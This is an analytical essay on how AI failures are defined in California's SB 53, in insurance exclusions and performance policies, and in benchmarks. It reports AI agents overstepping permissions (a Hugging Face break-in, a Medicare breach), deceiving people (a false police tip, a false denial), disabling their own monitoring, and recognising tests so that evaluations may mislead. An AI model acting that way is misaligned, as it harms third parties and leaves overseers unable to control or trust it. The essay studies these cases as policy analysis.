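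The fourth limb is the hardest to decide because it doesn't require an injury. The evaluation exception would protect OpenAI only if the company had designed the test to elicit deception against its own controls, and a test of hacking skill would not obviously qualify. The state would also have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and a model can escape without deceiving anyone. The deception would then have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment.

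According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. That conclusion is clearly right for the first three limbs on the known facts, and defensible for the fourth.

The injury condition is easy to apply, because hospital records can usually show whether someone was hurt. But it makes the duty to report depend on luck. If the same models had instead broken into a hospital's systems and delayed an operation, and the delay had hurt a patient, the third limb would probably have applied, even though the models' actions and OpenAI's containment failure would have been the same.

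### Whether to widen the definition

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the narrower law was a mistake. According to Pho, he says Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

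That wording comes close to defining autonomous action as going beyond permission, and it raises the same difficulty as the case of the hospital's booking agent. OpenAI could have argued that its staff had requested a high score on the evaluation and that the models were pursuing one. A court would probably have rejected this, but it would have had to decide how much a request covers.

The veto is one reason for the gap, and another is that SB 53 became narrower before it passed. A California State Senate press release about Wiener's bill listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents developers would have to report, with no mention of injury. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, later amendments added the injury condition.

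OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposed definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would drop the injury condition and would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face case. But "could" may be very broad, since a capable model might attempt this in a test with no real target. The proposal also leaves out an agent that deletes another company's data without reading it, or one that disables its own developer's monitoring.

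One argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could produce too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents perform a million tasks a day and exceed their permission in one task out of 10,000. If each of those events were reportable, this developer alone would send the state 36,500 reports a year, and SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report from a developer. Most would concern minor events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder, and the office might overlook the serious ones.

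Another objection to tighter rules is their cost. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said OpenAI could absorb the expense more easily than its competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These costs are a reason for caution about OpenAI's wider proposal, especially the monitoring and security duties. They are a weaker objection to reporting, since a company that already knows its model has broken into another company can report the break-in fairly cheaply.

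The volume argument supports having some threshold for reporting, but the threshold need not be injury. A law could require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without its consent and gets past a security control. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the wrong-folder case or security tests that the organisation had agreed to.

### When the developer writes the definition

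SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company writes some of the definitions that bind it. Two complaints against OpenAI by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, show what this can lead to.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with that rating, to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

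OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

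The dispute would be hard to settle even if everyone accepted OpenAI's reading. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If safeguards apply only once someone has proved autonomy, a developer with poor tests can release the model without them, whereas requiring safeguards until the developer has ruled autonomy out means that poor tests delay the release.

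OpenAI could have avoided much of this by revising the framework first. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly. SB 53's protection for statements made reasonably and in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework.

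The Midas Project's September complaint alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including "loss of control", and to give each a tier from one to three. Its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

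OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no category for loss of control.

This complaint is easier to check than the February one because an outsider can search the reports for a tier without measuring autonomy or guessing what OpenAI meant. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. OpenAI might have done the assessments without publishing them, which would explain the missing tiers but might not satisfy that requirement. Even a published tier would show only that OpenAI had made an assessment, since the company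 decides what "loss of control" means and how to test for it.

### How the companies describe their own cases

Most of what the public knows about agents exceeding their permission comes from the developers. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of them, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

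Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups cases by intention. It describes actions that Claude took on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. One Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). "Unintended" is a useful category because it includes events that harmed nobody. But it depends on the developer's intention, so it excludes actions that the developer intended and a website's owner had forbidden, such as those in Amazon's complaint about Perplexity.

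In two later cases at OpenAI, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation but thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, roughly meaning that the agents were too determined to finish the task. An outsider can check whether the monitoring was off, but checking whether the cause was benign would be much harder. Over-persistence also doesn't explain the denial very well.

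The table compares SB 53 with OpenAI's proposed wording and Anthropic's category, extended to actions inside a developer's own systems.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | "Unintended action" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal breach | Probably not, without an injury | Probably | Yes |
| False police tip | No | No, since it bypassed no security controls | Yes |
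| Weakened monitoring and false denial | Possibly, under limb 4 | No, since no third party was involved | Yes |

The last case is the best test of SB 53's fourth limb because it involved both monitoring and a false statement. But the limb requires the model to use deception *to* subvert the monitoring, so a lie told afterwards might not count unless it helped keep the monitoring off. The state would also need evidence that the episode demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

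### What reaches the state

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends that California ensure the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. It also lists how officials should triage that information among the choices that will shape the law for years. A wider definition would make triage more important, since officials would have more minor events to sort through.

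SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too. A company whose systems an agent had entered could file its own report, although the office doesn't have to review it. From January 2027 the office must also publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If break-ins without injuries remain outside the definition, the summary could make a year like 2026 look uneventful.

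New York and Illinois have also enacted rules on incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they determine that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The bill the legislature first passed covered models acting in ways no user had requested, much as SB 1047 did, but later amendments brought it closer to SB 53. The 72-hour deadline doesn't apply if the developer decides that an event falls outside the definition of an incident.

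## How insurance policies define AI losses

An insurer that wants to exclude AI losses has to define both AI and how closely it must be connected to a loss. If a policy defines AI carefully but excludes every loss "involving" it, the insurer could reject a claim for a van crash because an AI tool planned the driver's route. If the policy specifies the connection but doesn't define AI, the insurer and the policyholder may argue over whether a spreadsheet's forecasting function is AI.

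Most insurance policies once made no mention of AI, so they covered AI losses by default, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers want to end this because a single fault can lead to thousands of identical claims at once, and they have little loss history to help them price that risk. For example, one miscalibrated camera system on a production line can pass an entire defective batch.

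### Verisk's forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which protect businesses against ordinary claims from customers and the public. Coverage A of these policies is for bodily injury and property damage, while Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some privacy claims. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces the exclusions' wording.

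| Form | What it removes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Coverage A and Coverage B |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy section for products and completed work |

All three forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Verisk did not intend the definition to cover older kinds of AI, but the word "responses" may include some of them. For example, a trained model that examines a photograph of a weld and returns the word "defective" has created a response, though few engineers would call the model generative.

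None of the forms requires the AI to have failed. If a chatbot writes an advertisement exactly as asked and it defames a competitor, the exclusion would apply just as it would to a hallucination. Insurers can therefore avoid disputes like the one over Pieces's hallucination rate, but they have to show that the technology was generative AI and that the loss arose out of it.

### Other insurers' definitions

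Gale (2025) found no consistent approach in the wording of early AI exclusions (*AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, in the trade publication The Insurer).

W.R. Berkley adapted the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is separate from its definition of an AI incident. Berkley's version covers any machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Gale points out that even a statistical model might qualify. The definition would also cover a hiring tool that ranks applicants, which an exclusion limited to generative AI might not cover.

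Berkley wrote its AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. The full text, reprinted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, applies to "actual or alleged" use of AI by anyone, a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, and promises made by a chatbot. The exclusion could therefore bar coverage for a claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada, though an airline with a simple scripted chatbot could argue that it had not used AI.

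Cincinnati Financial's definition begins with "any technology that allows machines to mimic human thinking or learning", continues with much of the OECD text and ends with "in order to generate derived synthetic content". The opening suggests that the definition covers all AI, but the ending seems to limit it to generative AI. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", which is circular. Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content an AI tool produces rather than the tool itself, and later withdrew the filing.

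### One collapse under six wordings

Suppose a contractor designs and builds a covered walkway for the hospital. The contractor's engineer uses a generative AI tool to draft some of the drawings, and the tool specifies a steel beam that is too weak. The engineer checks the drawings but misses the mistake. The roof collapses under snow and injures a visitor.

In the table, each definition is assumed to appear in a policy that would otherwise pay but excludes injury "arising out of" whatever the definition covers. In the last column, the engineer instead draws the beam by hand but relies on a wrong snow estimate from an older model that predicts loads from weather records.

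| Wording | Generative tool specifies the beam | Older model predicts the snow load |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Probably excluded | Unclear, because a number might be a "response" |
| CG 40 48 | Covered, because bodily injury falls under Coverage A | Covered, for the same reason |
| Berkley | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
| Cincinnati | Probably excluded | Covered if the definition is limited to generative AI |
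| Frederick Mutual | Probably excluded | Depends on the ordinary meaning of "artificial intelligence" |
| Philadelphia (withdrawn) | Probably excluded, if the specification is AI content | Unclear, because the definition may not cover content from older tools |

The policy wordings mostly treat the generative tool the same way but differ on the older model. That difference could matter a good deal to a contractor, because construction firms used software to predict loads and costs long before chatbots existed.

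### "Arising out of"

The ISO forms link generative AI to the loss with the words "arising out of". Some summaries, including Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, add "or attributable to", which is not in the forms. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that "arising out of" is often broader than businesspeople expect, because AI need not be the only cause. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) says that even a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributes to a later claim.

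The case is harder if someone else also made a mistake. Say the supplier delivered steel that was 20% weaker than ordered. The table shows how many tonnes of snow the roof could hold with each combination of beam and steel.

| | Steel as ordered | Weak steel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beam | 15 | 12 |
| AI tool's beam | 11 | 8.8 |

If 10 tonnes of snow fell, the roof collapsed only because the beam was wrong and the steel was weak. The AI tool's mistake was a necessary cause, so the insurer would have a good argument for refusing to pay. If 13 tonnes fell, the weak steel would have brought the roof down even with the correct beam. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that courts have found cover where the injury could have happened independently of the excluded conduct. The insurer could reply that the AI tool's beam would also have failed with sound steel.

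To rely on the exclusion, the insurer would normally have to prove that the beam's size came from the AI tool and not from the engineer. The tool's saved history might settle this, if the contractor kept it.

Hamilton Insurance Group has used an even looser phrase, excluding claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse. If the engineer had used a chatbot only to tidy up the email sent with the drawings, Hamilton could argue that the claim involved generative AI. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) recommends that businesses negotiate to remove such phrases and to add an exception for incidental use of AI.

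### How courts read unclear exclusions

US courts generally interpret an unclear exclusion narrowly and against the insurer, usually on the grounds that the insurer wrote the policy and could have made it clearer. If Cincinnati's definition could reasonably mean either all AI or only generative AI, a court would probably choose the narrower meaning, and the contractor who relied on the older model would have cover.

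This rule is less useful against a clause that is broad but clear. Berkley's definition is broad, but a court could decide that it plainly covers a model that predicts snow loads. National Law Review argues that only sophisticated AI engineers may be able to understand the definition, and that claims handlers and judges will therefore read it differently. That criticism is fair for borderline cases such as simple statistical software, but it would be hard to argue that a chatbot falls outside the definition.

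Two other rules can help policyholders. An insurer generally has to defend an entire lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If the hospital also accused the contractor of bad welding, the insurer might have to pay the legal fees for the whole case, even if it owed no compensation for the beam. Courts have also refused to read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the cover a customer bought. A company whose only product is a chatbot could make that argument more convincingly than a contractor that mostly pours concrete. Policyholder Pulse is aimed at policyholders and emphasises the rules that favour them.

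Courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to an AI exclusion. As of July 2026 there was no leading case, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lyons also treats the main disputes as still to come.

A February 2026 ruling about Meta shows that an insurer may not need an AI exclusion to deny a claim. A Delaware judge held that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence against claims that its platforms had addicted children (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2026). The policies covered an "occurrence", and the judge found that the lawsuits alleged only intentional conduct. Shumaker expects insurers to argue similarly that a business deployed its AI intentionally. That argument would be weak against the contractor,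 who chose to use the tool but did not intend the beam to fail.

### How common the exclusions are

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Nearly all the records concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, and 2,369 of the 4,078 were already in force.

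These are filings, so they don't show how many policies include the forms. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states would presumably create 40 records, and insurers can choose whether to add a form in force to a policy. Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expects rapid adoption but thinks that some insurers will charge extra to cover the risk, or will hold back because they could lose customers.

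### The comparison with "silent cyber"

Insurers had a similar problem with computer attacks. About twenty years ago they realised that ordinary property and liability policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced, a problem that became known as "silent cyber". The drug company Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017. Its insurers relied on an old exclusion for warlike action, written with armed conflict in mind, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that it did not apply. The new AI exclusions at least name the technology, so a policyholder could not win on quite the same grounds.

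The market for AI insurance might also develop as cyber insurance did, with insurers excluding the risk from ordinary policies and selling separate cover for it. But separate cyber policies already existed when ISO added its cyber exclusions to general liability policies, whereas Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product (one sold under state approval) replaces the cover that the generative AI exclusions remove.

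Existing cyber policies would not fill much of the gap. According to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, they usually cover events such as break-ins and data breaches, so a loss from a wrong AI answer will not usually trigger one. Policies for technology errors fit better, but insurers are adding exclusions to those too.

### Policies with a metric and a floor

Insurers that sell cover specifically for AI failure have to define failure. One way is to set a minimum level of performance on a named metric and pay if the system falls below it. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, backs performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. Armilla, a start-up working with the Lloyd's insurance market, covers claims against a business whose AI performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it.

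The hospital's vendor could use such a policy to back a promise about its summary software. For example, it could promise that the patient's notes support at least 98% of the sentences in the summaries. Independent reviewers would check 500 randomly chosen sentences each month, and the policy would pay if more than 10 were unsupported.

A sample of that size would produce many false alarms. If 98.5% of the software's sentences are supported, the software is above the floor, and an average sample contains 7.5 unsupported sentences. But chance alone would push the count above 10 in about 14% of months. Over a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.86¹², or about 84%. If the reviewers checked 5,000 sentences a month and allowed 100 errors, false alarms would occur in well under 1% of months, but the reviewing would cost ten times as much. The insurer could instead require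 two bad months in a row, but it would then respond more slowly to a real decline.

The policy must also specify what the insurer pays. A fixed sum for each percentage point below the floor is quick to calculate, but it may be far more or less than the hospital's actual loss, a mismatch that insurers call basis risk. Paying the actual loss avoids this, but the parties then have to prove which losses the decline caused, and that could lead to the same kind of dispute as the phrase "arising out of".

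The policy pays nothing under either method if the software stays above the floor. A summary that wrongly says a patient has no penicillin allergy could kill the patient in a month when 99% of sentences were supported. If the summary left the allergy out, this metric would not count the omission as a mistake. In either case, the vendor might have no cover under the performance policy, and a form such as CG 40 47 could exclude the claim from its general liability policy.

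A floor would not help the contractor much either. One weak beam does not show that a general-purpose AI tool's error rate has changed, and perhaps nobody has measured that rate for structural drawings.

Other policies cover named events instead of a fall in performance. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* describes a policy for AI agents that covers hallucinations and unauthorised actions. The AIUC-1 certification scheme checks the agents' safety and reliability. Such a policy could cover a single disastrous error, but the parties still have to agree on what a hallucination is. Courts read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, so an insurer that left the word undefined would probably lose doubtful cases under either kind of clause.

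## Whether a definition can be both measurable and stable

An insurer that promises to pay when a metric falls below a floor needs the metric to mean the same thing on the last day of the policy as on the first. A sceptic could argue that no definition of an AI failure can offer this and still be precise enough to enforce. The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can enforce a term only if they have a test that they can repeat with the same result.
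2. A repeatable test has fixed tasks, fixed graders and fixed thresholds.
3. AI systems, their uses and their developers' incentives keep changing, so a fixed test stops tracking what the term means.
4. Revising the test to catch up changes what the parties owe each other.

If all four premises are true, drafters have to choose between a measurable definition and a stable one. A definition with a fixed test is measurable but drifts away from its meaning. Without a fixed test, a definition may keep its meaning, but nobody can apply it consistently. Premise 3 is mostly a claim about facts, and the speed of the drift matters because the hospital's contract may run for two years, while a statute may last for decades.

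### Systems that change under one name

In an early demonstration, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and on a second mathematical task from 83.6% to 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks over the same three months.

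The prompt asked the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged four, the length of "[No]". The June version called nearly every number composite (not prime), so it got about 99.8% of the composite numbers right and 2.4% of the primes. It would have seemed nearly perfect on a test made up only of composite numbers.

These results are good evidence that a score for one version reveals little about the next. They are weaker evidence for premise 3, because the meaning of "accuracy" had not changed. The March score was out of date, but repeating the same questions revealed a change that any buyer would want to know about. Chen and colleagues also cite a monitoring project, ChatLog, that found mostly smaller changes, of less than 5%, on common benchmarks.

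A product's behaviour can also change before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity test in which an early variant of OpenAI's model, without its external filters, rarely refused requests, while an updated variant refused them all. A contract that named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" would not distinguish between the two.

A published failure rate can change even when the product's name and launch date do not. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% in the early afternoon of 3 September, 2% by the evening and 4.2% again the next day. A vendor that had promised a rate of at most 3% would have gone from breach to compliance and back.

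OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. A few percentage points is as much as the 4.2% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed how many items the test contained. With 500 items, the 95% margin of error around 4.2% would be about 1.8 points either way, and with 5,000 it would be about 0.6. Without knowing the number of items, an outsider can't judge how much of the movement in the rate was chance.

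The software around a model can affect its score even more. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard set of tools and 99.9% with a more powerful set. A repeatable test therefore has to hold more constant than Premise 2 implies.

### Single answers and repeated ones

When people mostly asked chatbots single questions, the share of right answers was a reasonable measure of reliability. A company that runs the same task thousands of times a day without anyone checking the results needs the model to be right every time.

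*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models for both accuracy and consistency on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in families of four close variants, and each model tried every task six times. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. The paper estimates that, on average, these five would get all 16 tries at a family right, four for each variant, 86% of the time.

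Part of that drop comes from repeating the test. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get through 16 tries without a mistake only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular tasks. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total, so a tester who picked only one of them would have found few errors.

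GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its developer had promised "at least 95% reliability", the model would have met that promise only on the first measure. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure. This supports premise 3 better than the prime number example does. Neither measure is wrong, but as uses change, the older one captures less of what buyers mean by "reliable". The rates don't carry over to ordinary work, since Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that at least one earlier model had failed.

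### Tests that wear out

Tests also become less useful once models score close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" three benchmarks, with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the model, says OpenAI dropped two older security tests because recent models had saturated them.

A saturated test can no longer rank the best models, so it is useless for checking a claim like "industry-leading accuracy". But most contracts need a minimum standard, and a saturated test can still provide one. Nearly all drivers pass the eyesight test, but it still stops people who can't read a number plate from driving.

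Contamination does more damage. A test is contaminated if its questions, or close relatives of them, were in the model's training data. Suppose the hospital's contract fixes 1,000 recorded consultations as the test, and 600 of them end up in the training data for the vendor's next model. The new model hallucinates in 0.2% of sentences on consultations it has trained on and in 2% on new ones. If the summaries are equally long, its test result is:

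0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.92%

The vendor meets the 1% limit even though doctors on the wards see twice that rate. OpenAI was worried enough about exposure to old material that it built a new version of ExploitBench, one of the saturated benchmarks, using only software vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

Contamination can be accidental, but developers also have reasons to aim at the test. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version of this observation, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without cheating, because a developer who tries a hundred changes and keeps the ones that raise the score will keep some that don't otherwise improve the system.

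HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, has a weakness of this kind. Graders give points for each useful thing an answer contains, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI now deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
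| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

The adjustment is sensible, and it reverses the order of the two models. If a contract required a replacement to be "at least as good as GPT-5.5 on HealthBench", GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed under the old scoring and passed under the new. This is an example of premise 4, since improving the test changed which products would satisfy the contract.

### Graders who revise their criteria

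Keeping the questions the same doesn't help much if the graders' criteria change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people with coding experience grade an LLM's attempts to extract names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to work out what their criteria were. Five of the nine reinterpreted their criteria while grading.

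Two participants began by requiring every item the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. An answer with four proper nouns and one ordinary word would have failed early in the session and passed later. Another pair had the same rule against hashtags but meant different things by it. For "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave the name out, and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol.

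Short sessions with nine people provide limited evidence about how trained auditors with a detailed guide would do. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have made the criteria stable, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model produces new outputs. They compare this to a court, where criteria never fully settle because new cases keep arriving.

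Large developers revise their criteria too. Between system cards, OpenAI expanded its categories of misbehaviour from 6 to 11 and replaced the label "undermining evaluation validity" with "oversight gaming", which it considers more specific. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. These changes may be improvements, but anyone who had written the old label into a contract would now have to work out what it corresponds to.

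Using an AI grader with fixed instructions may not solve this problem, because the result can depend on which model does the grading. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon separately classify 1,492 cases in which a model had failed a task. The two graders agreed on the main cause in 84% of cases (kappa 0.81), which is better than many pairs of human graders. They agreed less about the models' manner. Claude found hedging in 19% of the failures and Gemini in 13%, so a 15% limit on hedging would have been exceeded under Claude's grading but not under Gemini's.

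Fixed instructions also need updating eventually, and checking that the new ones give the same results on old cases is not a sufficient safeguard. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that a revised rubric can preserve an AI judge's agreement with a benchmark while shifting its preferences on other material.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. At the second-highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

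According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, described test recognition in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as well. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes a system card in which Apollo drew a similarly cautious conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

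Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued each one. GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. It also showed awareness of a test more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, the reduction in flags was still about 57%, so the awareness the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement. The comparison could not rule out that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

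Even a secret, freshly written and carefully graded test can give misleading results if an AI system behaves differently when it appears to be under test. This should probably worry drafters who copy others' definitions more than any other evidence for premise 3, although it currently worries them least. If the hospital's booking agent asks permission only in situations that look like an audit, the hospital can learn little from the audit results about how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

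### Cases that nobody foresaw

A definition can also fail without anyone gaming it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture" in 1945. He imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The existing definition doesn't settle whether the substance is gold, because nobody had thought of such a substance. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because someone can make "heap" precise by choosing a number of grains, but nobody can write a definition that anticipates every discovery.

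The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (not Oliver Hart, the contract economist discussed earlier) brought the idea into law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars. Whoever wrote it may never have considered toy cars or roller skates, so an official has to decide whether it covers them based on the rule's purpose.

Suppose the hospital's contract defines a hallucination as a sentence that the transcript of the consultation doesn't support. The next version of the software also analyses the audio, and writes that the patient was short of breath while speaking. Anyone who plays the recording can hear this, but it isn't in the transcript because nobody said it. Under the contract, the sentence is a hallucination, even though it is accurate and would be useful to the doctor.

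Every general word in law has open texture, meaning that new cases can arise in which it is unclear whether the word applies. The problem is therefore not specific to AI definitions, but new cases arise faster with AI. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later.

### Confusing the concept with the test

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as the quality of a teacher. They call the thing being measured a construct and distinguish it from the procedure for measuring it. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach apply this approach to computer systems. They ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives similar results, and whether it is valid, meaning that it captures the intended construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains, in discussing AI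 graders, that random errors make a measure less reliable and systematic errors make it less valid.

*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) lists the seven components of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. The right-hand column below applies them to a test in which doctors compare the hospital's summaries with the patients' notes.

| Component | Question | The hospital's test |
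|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes |
| Content | Does it cover the whole of a coherent concept? | It misses omissions, if the hospital counts those |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | An automatic judge should give a similar count |
| Discriminant | What else does it pick up? | Gaps in the hospital's record-keeping |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Doctors should have to correct flagged summaries more often |
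| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already expect? | Contradictory notes should produce more errors |
| Consequential | What happens once people use it? | The vendor may pad summaries with safe sentences |

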